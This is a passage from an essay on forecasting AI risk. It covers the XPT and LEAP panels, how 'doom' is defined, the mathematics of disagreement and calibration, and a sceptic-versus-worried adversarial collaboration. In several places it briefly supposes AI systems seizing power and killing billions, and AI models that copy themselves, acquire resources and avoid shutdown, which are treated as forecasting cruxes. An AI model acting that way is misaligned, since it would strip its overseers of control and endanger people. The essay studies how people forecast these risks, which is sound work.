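By September 2024 a study led by Pavel Atanasov had collected forecasts from a few hundred people. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers can compare ways of asking by using questions with known answers, such as how likely a falling fridge is to kill someone. Early results suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate forecasts than others, though he didn't know whether this would hold up. Even if it does, it may not apply to extinction by AI, which has no historical rate as deaths from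 fridges do. Karger hopes to narrow that difference with intermediate questions, such as how likely lightning is to kill a random person 50 years from now.

### What counts as doom

People use "doom" for at least four outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, the death of a tenth of humanity, and a lasting loss of human control over the future. Humans could lose control without any of the other three happening.

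In Rosenberg and colleagues' question about extinction or permanent collapse, a collapse counted only if the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for a million years. The institute considered a broader definition that included permanent dystopias, but couldn't find a satisfactory way to specify when one had occurred.

One commenter on the results estimated that this definition covers only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes they expect from AI seizing power. They thought the economy would usually grow enormously after a takeover and the AI systems would keep some humans alive. The definition would exclude such a takeover even if AI systems killed billions of people on the way to power and then left the survivors a tiny share of the world's resources. Someone who accepts the commenter's estimate and sees a 40% chance of existential catastrophe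 from AI seizing power would have to answer 10% to the institute's question.

The gap between the sceptics and the worried experts also depends heavily on the outcome and the deadline.

| Outcome | Sceptics' median | Worried experts' median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or permanent collapse by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | about 170 |
| More than 60% of humans die within a five-year period before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 |
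| Within 1,000 years, AI causes extinction, or at least halves the population and greatly reduces wellbeing | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |

Karger takes the near-agreement over 1,000 years to mean that both groups are worried about AI but disagree strongly about timing. The broader outcome must also explain some of the agreement. Someone who hears only "0.12% against 20%" would probably not guess that the sceptics see a 30% chance of an AI disaster in the long run.

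People can interpret even a precisely worded question differently. The sceptics and the worried experts gave similar probabilities, 90% and 88%, that AI will exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. Yet the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450. Karger thinks the two groups may have imagined different degrees of progress when they read the same definition.

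### Forecasting what other forecasters will say

Readers can also mistake what a number refers to. In its first LEAP results, published in 2025, the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. But it had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, in December 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality.

An expert could answer 23% because they are certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", or because they see a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose it and otherwise expect nobody to. Only the second belief implies a 23% chance that the panel will judge progress to have been rapid. Similarly, a candidate whom forecasters expect to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. A panellist could also choose the rapid scenario as the "closest match" even if AI had failed to do several of the things it describes.

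Commenters pointed out both problems, and the institute rewrote the passage to match the question. The correction also changes what disagreement over the question means, because two experts who expect the same technology could give different answers if they disagree about how their colleagues will judge it.

The panel's AGI dates have a milder version of this problem, because they also depend on what the panel will conclude. A panelist who expects their colleagues to be slow to agree should give a later date than they would for AGI itself.

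### Who takes part

The institute advertised the XPT through existential-risk organisations, university departments, research labs, blogs and Twitter, and asked its contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and the institute selected 80 experts. Karger calls them a convenience sample and accepts that they were perhaps younger than most people's idea of an expert. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

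Far more experts than superforecasters then dropped out. Karger considers this a big problem for measuring how much people changed their minds, but he isn't very worried about the final medians, because the people who stayed hardly changed their forecasts. During the tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. If the more worried experts were more likely to leave, part of the drop in the experts' median could have happened without anyone changing their mind. Karger's argument also doesn't cover specialists who never applied.

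Grace and colleagues recruited from a list of published researchers and still found a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome, so the XPT's recruitment probably wasn't the only reason its experts gave such high numbers. But respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which may have encouraged them to give each one a few per cent.

Selection is probably strongest among people who work on AI for a living. People who choose to work on AI risk tend to be worried about it already, and few people who think powerful AI is a century away join a company that promises it within years. People in these jobs could still be right, since some may have chosen the work because they understood early what was coming.

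Where panellists work seems to make little difference to their forecasts of AI progress. *Introducing LEAP* compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, two groups at a time, and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%), when chance alone would produce about 5%. However, only 20 of the 76 people from industry worked at one of five leading AI companies, and these questions weren't about extinction.

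### The disagreement that remains

Misunderstanding can't explain most of the 170-fold gap between the sceptics and the worried experts. Both groups used the same definitions, and each participant spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that by the end the two groups largely understood each other's arguments, yet they hardly converged. The eightfold gap between the XPT's superforecasters and AI experts is less reliable because the experts were few and unrepresentative, but neither tiny probabilities nor differing definitions account for it.

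Wording also affects forecast dates, as shown by the gap of nearly 70 years between Grace and colleagues' two similar milestones. But it is unlikely to explain why the AI Futures Project expects very capable AI so much sooner than the LEAP panel does. If anything, AGI as LEAP defines it needs less ability than the AI the project forecasts, which would beat top experts at virtually all tasks. LEAP adds conditions about cost, commercial availability and the panel's agreement, but these would have to cause a very long delay to explain the difference between the two forecasts.

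When answers change this much with the wording, people probably don't hold them firmly. If a group's median is 2% in one survey and 1 in 30 million in the next, many of its members must have been far off at least once, and we can tell this without comparing them with anyone else. It is less clear whether they were overconfident. Someone who writes "1 in 30 million" to mean "very unlikely" has stated an extreme probability, but they were never very sure of it if they would abandon it once the question was rephrased.

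## How much error does disagreement prove?

When forecasters give different dates for the same event, most of them must be wrong. We can calculate their minimum average error from the differences between their dates, even when nobody knows the true date. The same calculation proves much less when forecasters disagree about the probability of extinction.

### The error identity

Suppose each member of a panel names the year in which some kind of AI will arrive. You can split each member's error into two steps, one from their own year to the panel's mean and one from the mean to the true year. Squaring the error gives the squares of both steps plus twice their product. Across the panel the products average out to zero, because the members above the mean exactly balance those below it. This leaves:

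average squared error = squared error of the panel's mean + between-forecaster variance

The between-forecaster variance is the average squared distance between the members' estimates and the panel's mean. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives the algebra line by line. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) traces the result back to at least 1983. Machine-learning researchers, who use it to study averages of several models' predictions, usually credit a 1994 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby, as *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) does.

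The squared error of the mean forecast can't be negative, so the panel's average squared error will be at least as large as the variance between its forecasters, whatever the outcome.

In a hypothetical panel of five people, the median dates are 2029, 2031, 2035, 2042 and 2050. Each person states a standard deviation of 4 years, so each expects to be off by about 4 years. The panel's mean is 2037.4 and its between-forecaster variance is 59.4. The square root of 59.4 is 7.7, so the panel's root-mean-square error (the square root of its average squared error) will be at least 7.7 years. That is almost twice what each member expects.

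| True date | Squared error of the panel's mean | Between-forecaster variance | Average squared error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 54.8 | 59.4 | 114.2 | 10.7 years |
| 2037 | 0.2 | 59.4 | 59.6 | 7.7 years |
| 2060 | 510.8 | 59.4 | 570.2 | 23.9 years |

This minimum applies to the panel as a whole. One member may still be exactly right, as the third will be if the date is 2035, but nobody can use the identity to tell which one.

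Agreement doesn't prove accuracy either. If all five had said 2035, the guaranteed error would be zero, but they could still be off by thirty years. The median AGI dates of the LEAP panel's experts and superforecasters are only three years apart, but both dates are far too late if the AI Futures Project is right.

The identity also shows why averaging helps. The squared error of the panel's mean is lower than the members' average squared error by exactly the variance between forecasters. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues tested this idea in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), using five AI forecasting systems and 113 yes-or-no questions. The best team of five forecasts came from four different systems. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy on its own, but leaving it out hurt the team most because its forecasts were the least like the others'. So disagreement is a bad sign for the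 typical member's accuracy, but it also means the group gains more from averaging.

### When does a spread show overconfidence?

A panel can be inaccurate without being overconfident. For example, the rain forecasters Ana and Bo are both calibrated, but their average Brier score is 0.115, and their disagreement accounts for 0.0225 of that.

To detect overconfidence, we have to compare the spread with the uncertainty that the forecasters state. We measure that uncertainty by the within-forecaster variance, which is the average of the forecasters' stated variances. For the hypothetical panel, it is 4 squared, or 16. Krüger calls a forecaster "realistic" if, on average over many questions, their squared errors match their stated variances, and overconfident if their squared errors are larger.

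If everyone on a panel is realistic, the average squared error over many questions equals the average within-forecaster variance. Putting this into the identity gives, again on average over questions:

within-forecaster variance = squared error of the panel's mean + between-forecaster variance

On average, a realistic panel's between-forecaster variance therefore can't exceed its within-forecaster variance. The two are equal only if the panel's mean is always exactly right.

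The hypothetical panel's between-forecaster variance is 59.4, far above this ceiling of 16, but on only one question. If a realistic panel always states a standard deviation of 4 years, its between-forecaster variance can average at most 16, so it could reach 59.4 on no more than 27% of questions. A spread this wide is a reason to suspect the five forecasters of overconfidence, and it would be close to proof if they produced one like it on every question.

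Surveys that publish only a combined forecast can hide the problem. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024), which uses the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, points out that "uncertainty" can mean either the average of the individual variances or the variance of the combined distribution. The second is larger because it also includes the variance between forecasters. For the hypothetical panel it is 75.4, a standard deviation of 8.7 years. Someone who saw only the combined forecast might think the panelists were suitably unsure, but 79% of that variance comes from disagreement among people who are each fairly sure.

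### Counting the intervals that can be right

Variance depends heavily on unlikely, extreme outcomes, which makes this test easy to pass. Suppose each of the five kept their forecast but added a 1% chance that AI arrives 300 years later than they expect. Their standard deviations would rise from 4 years to about 30. The panel would then pass easily, although their 80% intervals would hardly change.

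Counting intervals avoids this weakness. The highest hit rate the panel can achieve is the largest share of its 80% intervals that contain the same year.

If the five forecasts are bell curves, each 80% interval extends about 5 years on either side of its median. The intervals are roughly 2024–2034, 2026–2036, 2030–2040, 2037–2047 and 2045–2055. The years 2030 to 2034 fall inside three of them and no year falls inside more, so at most 60% of the intervals can contain the actual date. Calibrated forecasters' intervals would contain it 80% of the time on average. If the date falls between 2041 and 2044, only one of the five intervals will contain it.

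This test is also weak on a single question. On average, 20% of a calibrated panel's members miss, so 40% or more could miss on up to half of all questions. A calibrated panel of five could even give intervals that don't overlap at all on up to a quarter of questions, but only if its members tended to miss on the same questions and almost never missed on the rest.

### Forecasts of AI's economic effects

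Few surveys of AI forecasters record how unsure each person is. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) does so for the US economy in 2030 and 2050. Its respondents were economists, superforecasters, members of the public, and "AI experts" who work at AI companies or on AI policy. For several economic measures, each person gave a median and an 80% interval, once for the future as they expect it and once assuming rapid AI progress up to 2030. They also gave a probability of rapid progress.

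Individual uncertainty makes up about 84% of the variance in the economists' combined distribution for GDP growth in 2030, and disagreement makes up about 16%. Almost none of the disagreement (0.3% of the total variance) is about how likely rapid progress is. The spread between the economists guarantees a root-mean-square error of roughly 0.6 percentage points, which is less than their own stated uncertainty of about 1.4 points. Their disagreement therefore gives no reason to call them overconfident, though they could all be wrong in the same direction.

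The AI experts' forecasts of the labour force participation rate in 2050 look quite different. This rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, is now about 62%. The table shows how much of each group's total variance comes from individual uncertainty and from disagreement if AI progress is slow or moderate. The rest involves the rapid scenario.

| Group | Individual uncertainty | Disagreement | Disagreement divided by uncertainty |
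|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.279 | 0.516 | 1.8 |
| Economists | 0.466 | 0.322 | 0.7 |
| General public | 0.463 | 0.284 | 0.6 |
| Superforecasters | 0.598 | 0.176 | 0.3 |

The AI experts' central estimates of the participation rate under slow or moderate AI progress have a standard deviation of about 5.3 percentage points, while their own stated uncertainty is about 3.9 points. If that scenario occurs, their root-mean-square error will be at least 5.3 points, whatever the participation rate turns out to be.

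These figures depend on several assumptions. Karger and colleagues had only three points from each person's distribution, so they fitted a bell curve for GDP growth and a beta distribution, which stays between 0% and 100%, for participation. They never asked for a full distribution in the slow or moderate case, so they calculated it from each person's overall forecast, rapid-scenario forecast and probability of rapid progress.

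This calculation was impossible for some people because their overall interval was too narrow to fit with their other answers. The researchers dropped those responses. They dropped 7% of the economists' responses on GDP growth in 2030, but 24% of the AI experts' responses on participation in 2050. (For economists across all questions, the paper's text gives a range of 11% to 21%, but its table shows about 6% to 16%.) Since narrow intervals were one reason for dropping a response, the remaining experts probably look less overconfident than the full group would.

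Other features of the survey could exaggerate the disagreement. The group had only about fifty members before any responses were dropped, so a few extreme estimates could produce much of the spread. The experts may also have imagined different kinds of "slow or moderate" progress. The fitting is unlikely to explain the whole result, though, because disagreement also exceeds individual uncertainty in the rapid scenario, where the experts gave their intervals directly.

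The AI experts' disagreement exceeds the ceiling on only one of the ten combinations of measure and year, participation in 2050. A realistic panel could exceed the ceiling by this much on up to about half of its questions, so the result is only weak evidence that these experts are overconfident about jobs. The other nine combinations provide no evidence of overconfidence.

### How wide are forecasts of AI's arrival?

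Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of AI researchers allows a rough version of the same comparison for dates. They asked some respondents how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that the medians of the raw answers were 5, 20 and 50 years, so a typical researcher's 80% interval ran from about 5 to 50 years. The middle 70% of researchers' answers for a 50% chance ranged from 7 to 50 years.

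A typical researcher's own interval was therefore about as wide as the range of their colleagues' central estimates. Both ranges are skewed towards later dates, so it makes sense to compare ratios instead of years. The identity also holds for the logarithm of the waiting time. If the answers roughly follow bell curves on that scale, the between-forecaster variance is about 11% larger than the within-forecaster variance.

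That is just over the ceiling. A realistic panel would usually be well under it, since no real panel's mean is exactly right every time. The researchers' intervals were probably somewhat too narrow, but this is a rough calculation from group medians, and some of the spread may come from hasty answers. When Grace and colleagues instead gave people fixed years and asked for probabilities, the wait for a 50% chance rose from 17 years to 34.

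The best-known individual forecasters tend to have wide distributions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has a reputation for expecting powerful AI very soon. Earlier in 2026, he thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to at least match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would do so by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

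The philosopher Toby Ord, who argues that most people should have "broad timelines" like these, has a median date of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years from now. The median LEAP expert gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 50% chance by about 2057.

These three medians are 27 years apart, but 2045 lies inside all three 80% intervals. So the counting test doesn't show that any of the intervals must miss, even if all three people mean the same kind of AI. In 2023 Kokotajlo and two other researchers, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their distributions also overlapped a great deal, despite very different medians. Since then Kokotajlo's median has moved later and Erdil's has moved earlier.

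Some forecasts give little probability to outcomes that other forecasters consider likely. In early 2025 Dario Amodei wrote that AI comparable to a country of highly intelligent people would "almost certainly" arrive by 2030. Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. If both meant roughly the same kind of AI, Erdil gave even odds that it would arrive after 2045, which Amodei all but ruled out. The same evidence can hardly support both forecasts, but the conflict alone doesn't show which forecaster was overconfident.

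Some of the apparent disagreement also comes from comparing forecasts made at different times, since news in between can change people's views. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reports that Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The AI Futures Project's next update reported slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence. A fair test therefore needs forecasts made at about the same time.

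### Why the test is weak for extinction

The identity also works for yes-or-no questions if the outcome counts as 1 or 0. The average squared error is then the average Brier score. If a sceptic gives AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 a 0.12% chance and a worried expert gives it 20%, their mean is about 10%, and each is about 10 percentage points from it. The between-forecaster variance is therefore about 0.1 squared, so their disagreement proves only that their average Brier score is at least about 0.01. Always answering 50% would score 0.25.

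| Outcome by 2100 | Sceptic's score (0.12%) | Expert's score (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 0.000001 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Catastrophe | 0.998 | 0.64 | 0.82 |

Yet if the evidence supports a single probability, at least one of these two people is wrong by a factor of about 13 or more. The minimum of 13 applies if the correct probability is about 1.5%, which is 13 times the sceptic's figure and a thirteenth of the expert's. In that case, the sceptic's error would add only about 0.0002 to their expected Brier score, while the expert's would add about 0.034.

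Waiting for the outcome won't help much either, since survival to 2100 would favour the sceptic by only 1.25 to 1.

The ceiling on disagreement is no more useful here. A forecast of probability p has a stated variance of p × (1 − p), which is 0.001 for the sceptic and 0.16 for the expert. The average is 0.08, about eight times the between-forecaster variance, so their disagreement is well below the ceiling.

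A panel cannot fail this test if all its members give probabilities of 50% or less, however far apart they are. The within-forecaster variance is the mean probability minus the mean of the squared probabilities. The between-forecaster variance is the mean of the squared probabilities minus the square of the mean. If no probability is above 50%, each squared probability is at most half the probability itself, so the within-forecaster variance is at least half the mean probability and the between-forecaster variance is at most half of it.

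Replacing the sceptic with the XPT superforecaster who said at most one in 100 billion raises the guaranteed Brier score only from 0.0099 to 0.0100. This test therefore barely distinguishes a defensible small probability from an absurd one.

Disagreement still proves little error under a harsher scoring rule. Aitchison and colleagues note that a version of the identity holds for the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Under that rule, forecasts of 0.12% and 20% guarantee an average penalty of 0.095, compared with 0.69 for someone who always says 50%. Replacing 0.12% with one in 100 billion raises the guaranteed penalty to only 0.11.

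Disagreement about a yes-or-no question proves a lot of error only when forecasts are near opposite ends of the scale. Adamczewski found this pattern in the probabilities researchers gave for the automation of all occupations by 2100, with one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. If half of a panel says 2% and the other half says 98%, their average Brier score will be 0.48 whatever happens, almost twice as bad as always saying 50%. Their between-forecaster variance is about twelve times their within-forecaster variance. Forecasters of extinction rarely disagree this way, because few of them give probabilities near 100%.

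### Many forecasters, one outcome

Each question has only one outcome, however many experts answer it. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers, but high-level machine intelligence can arrive only once. A single surprise, such as a war that stops the production of advanced chips, could make most of a well-calibrated group wrong at the same time. A lucky outcome could likewise make an overconfident group look well calibrated.

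Asking the same people about more outcomes helps only if the outcomes are partly independent. GDP growth, unemployment and labour force participation in 2050 will all depend on how AI develops. Someone who misjudges AI will probably be wrong about several of them, and those errors should count as little more than one.

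## Could the forecasters all be calibrated but hold different information?

The best defence of people who disagree about AI risk is that they know different things. If they are in the same position as the rain forecasters Ana and Bo, none of them has to be overconfident.

Mathematicians have worked out how far calibrated forecasters with different information can disagree. They call people's probabilities coherent if those people started with the same beliefs, learned different things and reasoned correctly from what they learned. *Contradictory Predictions* (Burdzy and Pal, 2019) describes two such experts as sharing a worldview. If one of them learned everything the other knows, they would reach the same conclusion.

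### Two experts and eleven balls

Suppose someone draws a ball from a drum of balls numbered 1 to 11, and two experts, Dee and Eli, estimate the chance that the number is 1 or 2. Dee learns only whether it is ball 1, and Eli learns only whether it is ball 2.

| Ball | Dee's probability | Eli's probability | Is it 1 or 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10% | yes |
| 2 | 10% | 100% | yes |
| 3 to 11 | 10% | 10% | no |

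If Dee learns that it isn't ball 1, ten balls remain and one of them is ball 2, so she says 10%. Over many draws, the event happens every time she says 100% and a tenth of the time when she says 10%. The same goes for Eli. Both are perfectly calibrated, yet their forecasts differ by 90 percentage points in two draws out of eleven, or 18% of the time.

Burdzy and Pal use the same construction, without the balls, and prove that no two coherent experts can be that far apart more often.

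### How far apart can calibrated people be?

For any gap d above one half, the chance that two coherent experts' probabilities are at least d apart is at most 2(1 − d)/(2 − d). For a gap of 90 percentage points (d = 0.9), this is 0.2/1.1, or about 18%. At 50 points the chance can be 100%, because an expert who knows nothing about a fair coin toss and another who has seen the result will always be 50 points apart.

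Larger panels have much more room to disagree. Cichomski and Osękowski (2022), in *Contradictory predictions with multiple agents*, prove that for n calibrated experts, the chance that at least two forecasts differ by d or more is at most n(1 − d)/(2 − d), capped at 100%. They also show that this is the lowest possible limit.

| Gap between the highest and lowest answers | Two experts | Five experts | Eleven experts |
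|---|---|---|---|
| At least 60 points | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| At least 75 points | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| At least 90 points | 18% | 45% | 100% |
| At least 99 points | 2% | 5% | 11% |

Eleven forecasters can all be calibrated even if their highest and lowest forecasts are always 90 points apart. Suppose they forecast events that happen half the time. Whenever an event is going to happen, one of them says 100%, nine say 90% and one says 10%. Whenever it isn't, one says 0%, nine say 10% and one says 90%. Who gives which answer is random each time. Events given a 90% chance then happen nine times out of ten, and the other forecasts also match how often the events happen, so every forecaster is calibrated. A 90-point gap between the most and least worried members of a panel of eleven or more therefore doesn't prove that any of them is miscalibrated.

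Few people put the chance of extinction from AI above 50%, so these limits on enormous gaps seldom apply. A more useful limit depends on the probability p that the forecasters started from. *Bounds on the Probability of Radically Different Opinions* (Burdzy and Pitman, 2019) shows that the average gap between two coherent experts is at most 2p(1 − p).

*Maximal Spread of Coherent Distributions* (Cichomski, 2020) gives a short proof of the limit on the average gap between two experts' probabilities. The gap between two numbers is twice the larger one minus their sum. Each expert's probability averages p, so the sum averages 2p. An older theorem limits the average of the larger probability to p(2 − p). The average gap is therefore at most 2p(2 − p) − 2p = 2p(1 − p).

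| Shared starting probability | Limit on the average gap | Limit on the chance of a gap of 20 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 points | 10% |
| 5% | 9.5 points | 48% |
| 10% | 18 points | 90% |

The 10% in the top row is an upper bound. If someone starts at 1%, their later answers must average 1%, so they can end up at 20% or more in at most one case in twenty. With two people, at least one of them ends up that high in at most one case in ten.

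These limits apply to differences in percentage points, but coherence doesn't limit ratios. Starting from 1%, one expert might learn nothing while another learns something that almost settles the matter, and the second would then say something like one in a billion about 99% of the time. So this defence can explain the 170-fold ratio between the sceptics and the worried experts, but it may have trouble with the 20-point difference. If both groups started near 1%, the worried experts must have seen evidence of a kind that turns up at most one time in twenty. If they started near 10%, a 20-point gap would be unremarkable.

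The limits also assume that nobody picked the two experts for their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute did pick its two groups for their answers, which is like choosing the most extreme pair from a large panel. The superforecasters and AI experts in the XPT are a fairer test, because the institute recruited them without looking for disagreement. Their medians for extinction by 2100, 0.38% and 3%, are 2.6 points apart. If we treat each group as one person and suppose that both started at 2%, the average gap could be as large as 3.9 points, so different information could easily account for the 2.6-point gap.

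Different information can't explain every pattern of disagreement, though. Suppose one forecaster always gives less than 5% and another always gives more than 5% for the same series of events. They can't both be calibrated, because the events would have to happen both less and more than 5% of the time. Burdzy and Pitman prove that two coherent experts can't always be on opposite sides of a threshold, even if they sometimes swap sides, because the event can only have one frequency in the cases where one expert is below the threshold and the other is above it.

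The XPT's experts gave higher probabilities than its superforecasters for every cause of extinction they were asked about, including nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. If the experts merely knew more, some of what they knew should have been reassuring. The pattern is what one would expect if the two groups started from different beliefs, though a handful of related risks is too few to prove it. Another explanation is that people who learn reassuring things about a danger stop specialising in it.

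### Why talking should end the disagreement

Private information is a good explanation for disagreement between people who haven't heard each other's views, but a much weaker one once they have.

The economist Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people start with the same beliefs, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two people have different evidence. "Common knowledge" means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

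The reason is similar to the argument about opposite sides. Suppose it is common knowledge that Dee says 60% and Eli says 40%. Then both can identify a set of situations in which Dee always says 60% and Eli always says 40%. Since both reason correctly, the event must happen in 60% of those situations and also in 40% of them, which is impossible.

John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis described how people could reach that point in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982). Two people take turns announcing their probabilities, and each revises after hearing the other. If there are only finitely many things they could have learned, they agree after finitely many rounds, without having to reveal their evidence.

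Dee and Eli need only one round. If Dee announces 100%, Eli realises that she has seen ball 1 and jumps from 10% to 100%. If both announce 10%, they already agree, but each realises that the other hasn't seen a winning ball either, and both drop to 0%. They don't settle on the average of their first forecasts in either case.

Forecasters can agree without having pooled all their evidence. If two people each toss a coin in secret and estimate the chance that the coins match, both will say 50%, and neither will learn anything from the other's estimate. They would have to show each other the coins to find out whether they match.

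An engineer may be forbidden to describe an unreleased AI model, but an outsider who trusts the engineer's honesty and judgement can still learn from the probability the engineer gives. The theorem also requires that the outsider be unable to predict which of them will be more worried after they talk. An outsider who expects the engineer to remain more worried, and to have good reason, should already be more worried.

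### Do people have to start from the same beliefs?

All these results assume that everyone started with the same probabilities, which economists call a common prior, and there are good reasons to doubt that they did.

The rules of probability determine how people should revise a belief when they get new evidence, but not what they should believe before they have any. Two people could therefore follow the rules perfectly and still disagree forever, if one started out thinking that the world rarely changes abruptly and the other didn't. These starting beliefs, called priors, are also hard to identify in real people, because nobody remembers what they believed before they had any evidence.

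In their 2004 paper *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson argue that this explanation is too easy. People's starting beliefs depend partly on accidents, and disagreements usually persist because each person assumes they reason better than the other. Yet people object when someone else makes that assumption without grounds. Cowen and Hanson conclude that most disagreements are dishonest in the sense that the people involved don't meet the standards of reasoning they apply to others.

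Their argument is strongest when neither side has any special reason to trust itself. It is weaker for AI risk, where both sides can point to something. Superforecasters have a record of accurate short-range forecasts, and AI researchers know the technology. Each side may sincerely think that the other has made a mistake. In that case Aumann's theorem doesn't apply even if they have a common prior, because it requires each person to take the other's correct reasoning for granted. (Whether people ought to give more weight to those who seem equally competent is a separate question, which comes up later.)

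We can't tell from theory alone how much of the disagreement comes from private information. But if most of it does, forecasters who spend a long time explaining their forecasts to one another should end up with much closer estimates.

### What happened when the forecasters talked

In the XPT, the AI experts and superforecasters did not both move toward each other. The gap between their median forecasts for extinction by 2100 halved in percentage points, but only because the experts' median fell from 6% to 3%. The superforecasters' median also fell slightly, away from the experts'. As a ratio, the gap narrowed from twelvefold to eightfold.

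Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the narrowing is statistically significant if one treats the forecasts as independent, but that he doesn't put much weight on it. Public attention to AI safety was growing at the time and might have reassured the experts regardless of what the superforecasters said. Many of the experts had also dropped out.

The discussions didn't always give people a reason to change their forecasts. Karger described an expert who based a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster who replied that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence. They got no further. On other questions, someone would point out a fact that another person had overlooked, and that person would revise their forecast. This second kind of exchange is what we would expect if people disagreed because they held different information, but it didn't happen often enough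 to close the gap between experts and superforecasters.

The format could be to blame, since participants typed messages on a website, had dozens of other questions to answer, and had nobody to guide the argument. The institute's next project fixed most of these problems.

### Two months of argument about AI

For eight weeks in April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together eleven sceptics and eleven people worried about AI. The sceptics had all given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the XPT, and their reasoning had impressed the organisers or other participants. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. The organisers expected them to put the chance of extinction above 10%, and had found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Several of them also had strong public records on short-range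 forecasts.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median worried participant. The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century might be pivotal, and most attended question sessions with AI risk specialists, including one from DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarise the other's view. Moderators ran most of the calls and stepped in when written discussions turned hostile.

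| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public were reacting to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians were starting to take the danger seriously. A fourth had reconsidered how often other species died out after humans arrived, a fifth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that wouldn't count as one, and the sixth gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them. So even the small convergence came more from the news than from the other side's arguments.

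The two sides seem to have understood each other's arguments and still disagreed. At the end, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics' main arguments were that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is very hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The worried participants listed nearly the same points when they summarised the sceptics' case. The sceptics summarised the worried participants' case about as well, mentioning the difficulty of controlling AI's goals, the speed of progress and the commercial pressure to be careless.

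Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against misunderstanding in one place and strong evidence in another. "Moderate" seems right. Some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them, and being able to summarise an argument is a fairly weak test of understanding it. Someone who has spent years working with AI models may have a feel for them that no summary conveys. The sceptics had also already taken part in the XPT's debates and still said less than 1%, so they were probably harder to persuade than most people.

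### What would change their minds?

The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer together. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and participants made forecasts on the most promising ones.

The best question was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the question's effect with the pair of participants for whom it made a middling difference, a sceptic and a worried participant given the aliases Blake and Yael.

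| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If the organisation finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Combining Blake's and Yael's views gives about a 22% chance that the answer will be yes. On that basis, Rosenberg and colleagues expect the gap between them to shrink by about 5%, to 21.5 points. (Weighting the two possible gaps directly gives 21.7.) A yes would widen the gap, but it shrinks on average because a no is more likely and would reassure Yael.

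Part of the reason no question did better is arithmetic. A consistent person's possible future estimates have to average out to their present one, so someone at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%. A sceptic at 0.12% can give at most a 0.6% chance of ever reaching 20%. Anyone who gives so low a probability has to expect their estimate to change little, so it would be unfair to call the sceptics closed-minded for expecting that.

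The worried participants would give more weight than the sceptics to the opinions of AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If at least three of five well-known alignment researchers had halved their own risk estimates by 2030, the median worried participant would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic wouldn't move at all. One sceptic explained that these researchers thought so differently that a change in their views wouldn't be a good enough reason to follow them. But if the median superforecaster from the XPT came to put the risk at 5% or more, the median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1%.

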